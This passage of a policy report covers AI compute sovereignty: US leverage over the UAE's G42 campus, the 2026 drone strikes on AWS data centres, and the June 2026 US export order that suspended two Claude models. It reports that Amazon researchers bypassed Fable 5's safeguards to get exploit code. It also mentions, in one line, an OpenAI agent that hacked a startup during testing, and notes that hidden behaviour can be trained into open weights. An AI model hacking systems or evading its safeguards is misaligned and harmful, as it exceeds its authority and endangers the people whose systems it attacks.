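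Approving chips in batches gives the US government continuing influence. It can check how G42 handles one delivery before allowing the next, and the campus will need new chips every few years even once complete. American officials were particularly worried about G42 because it used to have close ties to Chinese companies. It agreed to remove Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

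Several legal systems apply to the campus at once. Richardson and colleagues observe that, besides the host country and the operator's home country, another country may assert a claim if a site stores its residents' data.

| | What the UAE can do | What the United States can do | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Inspect, tax, close or seize them | Set licence conditions, restrict resale and new uses, refuse more chips | Few |
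| Model weights | Order people on its territory to give access, or seize the hardware | Give orders to the American developer and operator | Few |
| Customers' data | Apply its own data and security laws | Demand data that an American company controls | The customer's home country may restrict transfers |

Physical possession of the model weights matters more than legal title. If the UAE government took over the site in a dispute, OpenAI could sue, but a court order would not retrieve copied weights. Confidential computing offers little assurance against a state that holds the hardware, so OpenAI might prefer to keep its most capable models elsewhere. The Diffusion rule would have required licences to export the most advanced closed weights, but the November rule removed that requirement. The US government restricted two Claude models by a separate order in June 2026.

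The UAE gets far more computing power than it could build with its own technology, and a place in an industry that it hopes will outlast oil. In return, it gives up some of its freedom to choose customers and suppliers. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. The US government gets a customer that has turned away from Huawei, and some oversight of a campus that Chinese companies might otherwise have helped to build. In exchange, it allows chips and possibly model weights to be placed in a state that it doesn't control, in a region where it may have to defend them.

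### The drone strikes of March 2026

In the first days of March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports Amazon's confirmation that drones had "directly struck" two in the UAE and that another drone had come down near the third, in Bahrain. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and that the water used to put out fires did further damage in some places.

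Banking, payments, ride-sharing, food delivery and business software were disrupted. Amazon expected a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions, but customers under a strict localization rule could not do so.

The data centres that Iran struck may have had military value. The US armed forces use AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The strikes may have been the first wartime attack on a hyperscaler's data centres. The article suggests they were possibly the first on any data centres, but Russian forces had attacked Ukrainian ones four years earlier.

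Availability zones are a poor defence against military attack, because an enemy can target several on the same night. Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that a data centre has a fixed location that drones can reach. A 5-gigawatt campus is much harder to hide or spread out than an ordinary cloud region.

Iran also threatened other data centres in the region. Whether companies should build elsewhere depends on the likelihood of an attack and the price of electricity. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the full five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $190 billion. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that destroyed a tenth of it, the expected loss would be $190 million a year. At full power the campus would use about 44 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so paying one cent less per kilowatt-hour for electricity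 than at another site would save about $440 million a year.

On these made-up odds, cheap power would outweigh the damage to property. The calculation leaves out what customers lose when a service stops and the difficulty of replacing chips during a shortage. The result would also be very different after a second war. Training is probably the safer use for such a site, if the lab regularly saves its progress elsewhere, because interrupting a training run doesn't disrupt hospitals or banks. But a lab that trains in Abu Dhabi puts its newest weights there, which may make them harder to keep secret.

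The cost of the campus also includes air defence, which neither an export licence nor a cloud contract covers. If the campus becomes important to American AI companies, Iran will have more reason to attack it and the US government will have more reason to protect it.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Many of these rules depend on cloud companies to check customers, keep records and refuse service. Heim and colleagues proposed this role for them in earlier research, which Richardson and colleagues build on. A cloud company already knows who pays the bill and how many chips a customer is using. It can also cut off a customer at once, whereas a chipmaker loses track of a chip after selling it.

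Richardson and colleagues see this as an addition to export controls because it works on chips that are already abroad. American companies run so many of the large data centres abroad that the government could reach a lot of computing through a few firms. The method works less well where customers can switch to other providers. Saudi Arabia is one of only five countries in which the researchers found both American and Chinese operators. Techkoll reports that Malaysia is building two sovereign AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

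A provider also has to know what its customer is running to apply the exemption for recommender systems, but confidential computing is meant to hide this from the provider. The provider can still count the chips a customer uses and check who owns the customer. For anything else, it must take the customer's word or ask for proof of which program is running. European ministries worried about American access will want the strongest encryption available, but American officials looking for Chinese training runs may not want it used.

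Brackett's objection that companies can get around nationality rules applies to customers as well as providers. BIS tries to prevent this by requiring checks on direct and indirect ownership, but a determined buyer can use several layers of companies, each of which makes the check more expensive. Her preferred test, whether a service is technically secure, would not solve this problem either, because a perfectly secure data centre could still rent 15,000 chips to Tencent.

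The cost of checking is the main reason to fear that gatekeeping entrenches the hyperscalers. Suppose a proper compliance team costs $2 million a year. A neocloud that rents out 2,000 chips at $3 an hour takes in at most $53 million a year, so the team costs nearly 4 per cent of its revenue. At the same price, a hyperscaler with 500,000 chips takes in up to $13 billion and could pay for a team ten times as large with less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. It also has lawyers who know the licensing officials and a long record to show them.

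Some of this advantage reflects real differences in security, which the rules should take into account because the product is worth stealing. The rest comes from how governments write the rules. The threshold of 760 H100s exempts small data centres from needing a licence to serve Chinese customers, though they still have to know who their customers are. The exemption for American companies in the five added countries has a weaker justification, because it depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on how well it checks its customers. BIS could offer the same exemption to any provider that passes an audit, wherever it is based. That would help careful Malaysian or Brazilian companies compete, and give the bureau more companies besides the hyperscalers to screen customers.

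## The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of two Claude models

American chip rules restrict what a data centre can buy and whom it can serve. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and barred every foreign national from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both off for everyone for nearly three weeks.

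The order covered almost everyone outside the United States, including its closest allies, whereas the American sanctions that preceded Karim Khan's loss of his Microsoft email had named one official.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

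The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

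The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026). The requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the letter did not order a general shutdown.

A second letter, on 26 June, let listed American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. DW reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances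 changed.

The last condition, that Anthropic report malicious activity to the US government, matters to foreign customers because the activity reported may be their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which would not reassure a French or Canadian ministry.

### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called this a grave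 danger and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every developer to this standard.

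Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could also find them, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the order did not deny a Chinese intelligence agency any capability described in the Amazon report, because the agency could already download models that had it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders have little evidence to weigh against it because the government gave the company no written details of the danger at the time.

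The government's caution is still understandable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A bypass that removed all of the safeguards would have made those skills available to the public. Testers had found no such bypass in thousands of hours of work, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. The company has since trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

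Amazon's role is awkward because it is also Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. A responsible partner should report flaws, and Amazon itself lost a product it had been selling for three days. But a lab that sees a partner's report lead to a government order may hesitate to give that partner early access to its next model, and fewer people would then test it.

### Is using a model an export?

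The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia.

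The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineering firm in California that shows controlled designs to an Indian employee on a work visa has exported them to India. Companies with foreign researchers had dealt with this rule for years, but the government had not used it before to stop people from using an AI model.

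A user who types a question and reads an answer has probably not received any controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the government might be controlling. The model's weights fit the law best, but users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some answers might count as technology if they help to build a controlled item such as a cyberweapon. That would support a ban on those answers, but on all use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

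A ban on access itself is the hardest to justify. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act is also based on the assumption that BIS needs a new power to control remote use.

The government could argue that a model's answers count as exports because a foreign lab can extract much of the model's ability by training another model on a huge number of them, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the article reasons, a model's answers should not all count as exports just because someone could laboriously copy the model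 from them.

The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, whereas the order covered Canadians and Britons. The government could defend this breadth by noting that a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in Toronto, but the same argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and issued the public notice required by the emerging-technology law, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. In July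 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that orders issued by letter do not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Sorting users by nationality

In theory, Anthropic could have obeyed by blocking only foreigners. Under the export rules, a foreigner for this purpose is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. But a cloud provider usually knows a connection's apparent location and the country the payment comes from, and neither establishes a person's nationality.

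| User | Location | Billing country | Did the order apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer on a work visa, employed by an American firm | Boston | United States | Yes |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | Chicago | United States | No |
| American working for a French firm | Paris | France | Apparently, because the letter covered any foreign destination |
| AI agent working for a Canadian firm | Server in Virginia | Canada | Probably, since the results go to foreigners |

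Even a very good check would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose that a service has a million users, of whom 400,000 are foreign. If its check misses 0.5 per cent of the foreigners, it admits

400,000 × 0.005 = 2,000

people who needed a licence. If it also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 600,000 Americans, it locks out 6,000 legitimate users. Anthropic's user base was hundreds of times larger.

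The foreigners who got past the check would tend to be those with the most reason to evade it. An intelligence officer has more reason than a Belgian student to forge an American passport, and can instead use an American's stolen password. A check that stops 99.5 per cent of ordinary foreigners might therefore stop very few of the people the government was worried about. The company would also have to store identity documents for a large share of its users, and those documents would be valuable to thieves. Brackett's doubts about whether segmentation improves security apply especially here.

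Foreign users are even harder to identify among business customers. A software company may connect its product to Claude with a single digital key, so the requests of all its employees and customers arrive under that key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies would have to trace every internal tool and autonomous agent that might pass a foreigner's request to a controlled model. Anthropic could not have traced these for all its customers in one evening.

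Segmentation works better when a service checks people before letting them in, as AWS does on its clouds for classified American work. The government moved towards a more practical approach on 26 June, when it approved organisations instead of individuals and exempted their foreign staff. A list of approved organisations suits a few power companies and banks that defend important systems, but not a service open to the public, where someone would have to approve each business customer.

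### The shutdown on three clouds

Customers could not avoid the shutdown by using a different cloud. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from every version of its programming assistant. Anthropic later promised to re-enable access on Google Cloud and Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, so customers there had lost the model too.

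Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records that on 10 June AWS listed the model in two regions, Virginia and Stockholm. Hosting in Sweden did not protect access to the model when the order came two days later. When the model returned, AWS listed it in five regions, including Ireland and Japan. The added regions bring the model closer to customers and give them more choice about where it processes their data, but Anthropic and Amazon would still have to obey another such order.

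Amazon's sovereign cloud in Brandenburg would probably have failed too, because both the developer and the cloud's owner are American.

A French-controlled cloud such as S3NS would have had a better chance of keeping the model running if Anthropic had already given it a copy of the weights. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, and nobody could have switched off the French machines from the United States. However, American export law still applies to technology after it leaves the country, so the Commerce Department could have written to the French company as well, and Anthropic could have ended its licence to use the model. The arrangement would have given customers more time and perhaps a stronger position in negotiations.

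The order also makes such arrangements less likely. A copy of the weights is hard to get back once it is in France, so the US government has a reason to object before the copy leaves the United States.

Fable 5 also raised a separate conflict between security and sovereignty. Anthropic keeps the model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas GitHub's customers could use the older Claude models with no retention. A European hospital that wants the newest model must therefore let an American company store its prompts for up to 30 days, and an American court could order their disclosure.

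### How allies and customers reacted

The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not grant access. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, The Edge Singapore reports. G7 leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details.

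Some of the reaction exaggerated the immediate damage. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), a British member of Parliament says that hospitals had suddenly lost Fable 5. They can hardly have come to depend on it in three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the other older models kept working throughout. The Next Web lists the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations cut off from Mythos 5, but also writes that Anthropic had still been discussing whether to give the agency access. An order against a model that customers had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

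Cybersecurity teams had the best grounds for complaint. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Teams that had been using Mythos 5 to repair software, including American teams, lost access to it for two weeks or more. When a government withholds such a tool to keep it from attackers, more flaws also go unrepaired.

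The order may also have worked against the Trump administration's programme to export full-stack American AI packages. Brookings argues that such exports are difficult if the government refuses foreigners the most advanced models and treats allies as adversaries.

### What has changed since June

The law on access to models has changed little. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part, which makes the process less voluntary than it sounds. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

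Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They were responding to an OpenAI agent that had hacked a startup during testing. One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the House letter questioning the June order, so he evidently objected more to how the government had acted than to its having the power to act. Anthropic similarly accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process with clear technical standards. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress creates such a process, the government can suspend a developer's main product with little notice.

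The order's main result for customers so far has been advice. Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies list every tool that calls a frontier model, check which model would take over if one became unavailable, and review their supplier contracts. A contract can require prompt notice, a refund or a substitute model, but it cannot make a supplier ignore a government order. The European purchasing law that the Commission proposed nine days before the order would not protect customers from losing a model either, because it rates clouds and not the models they host.

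### Keeping access after another order

Customers have several ways to prepare, and they protect against different things.

| Fallback | Would it have worked in June? | Loss of capability | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model through another cloud | No | None | One more company handles the data |
| Older model from the same developer | Yes | Newest abilities | Little |
| Another American developer | Yes, with its existing models | Usually small | A second set of accounts and permissions to protect |
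| European developer | Yes | Larger for difficult work | Depends on a smaller firm's defences |
| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | Yes | Depends on the model and the task | The customer must secure and monitor everything |

A second American developer is the easiest of these options to arrange for a company that wants a model of similar quality. The company has to test its work on both models and keep both connections secure. Having a second developer protects it from an order against one developer, but not from a policy that covers all American developers. In late June, a European firm that switched from Claude to OpenAI could have used GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6 unless it was on the approved list.

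Using a European developer removes most of that risk, at least for customers in the developer's own country. A German ministry that relies on Mistral still depends on a foreign company, though a French one may worry it less than an American one. Nolan reports that Mistral's models lag behind American ones and that the company was in talks to raise $3.5 billion. That is about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

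European politicians and researchers disagree about whether to close this gap. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather develop smaller and more efficient models, and questions whether a difference of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race. She is probably right for tasks such as drafting letters or sorting applications, but a small gap could matter a lot to a team defending a power grid, because the attackers may have the better model. A European model that caught up would need equally good protection from theft, and its own government might want to restrict it.

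Open-weight models give the firmest guarantee of continued use. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch the model off remotely. The developer may stop publishing new versions, but the old one keeps working as long as the customer has chips and electricity.

Running a large model is expensive. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the customer needs at least 25 of them to hold the model, which costs about $657,000 a year if each rents for $3 an hour. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the minimum to seven chips and about $184,000, usually with some loss of quality. A ministry with thousands of users could justify the expense more easily than a small clinic, which might share a machine with others or settle for a smaller model.

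The customer also takes over the developer's security work. No outside team watches for misuse, and anyone who controls the machine can remove the model's safeguards. Running the model on local machines stops it from sending documents abroad if the customer also controls its network connections. But the developer may have trained hidden behaviour into the weights, which is very hard to detect by inspection. Criminals and hostile states can also use the same published weights, so a government that promotes open models for the sake of access must accept more misuse as the models improve.

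Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them creates a different dependence. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs called this adoption a security risk and said removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

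China could not withdraw a copy of a Chinese model that a European ministry had already downloaded. But if the chairs' proposal became law, a European company that sells to the US government might have to keep Chinese models out of its American work. An American or European open-weight model would avoid that problem, and a customer could keep running it even if the US issued another order like the one in June.
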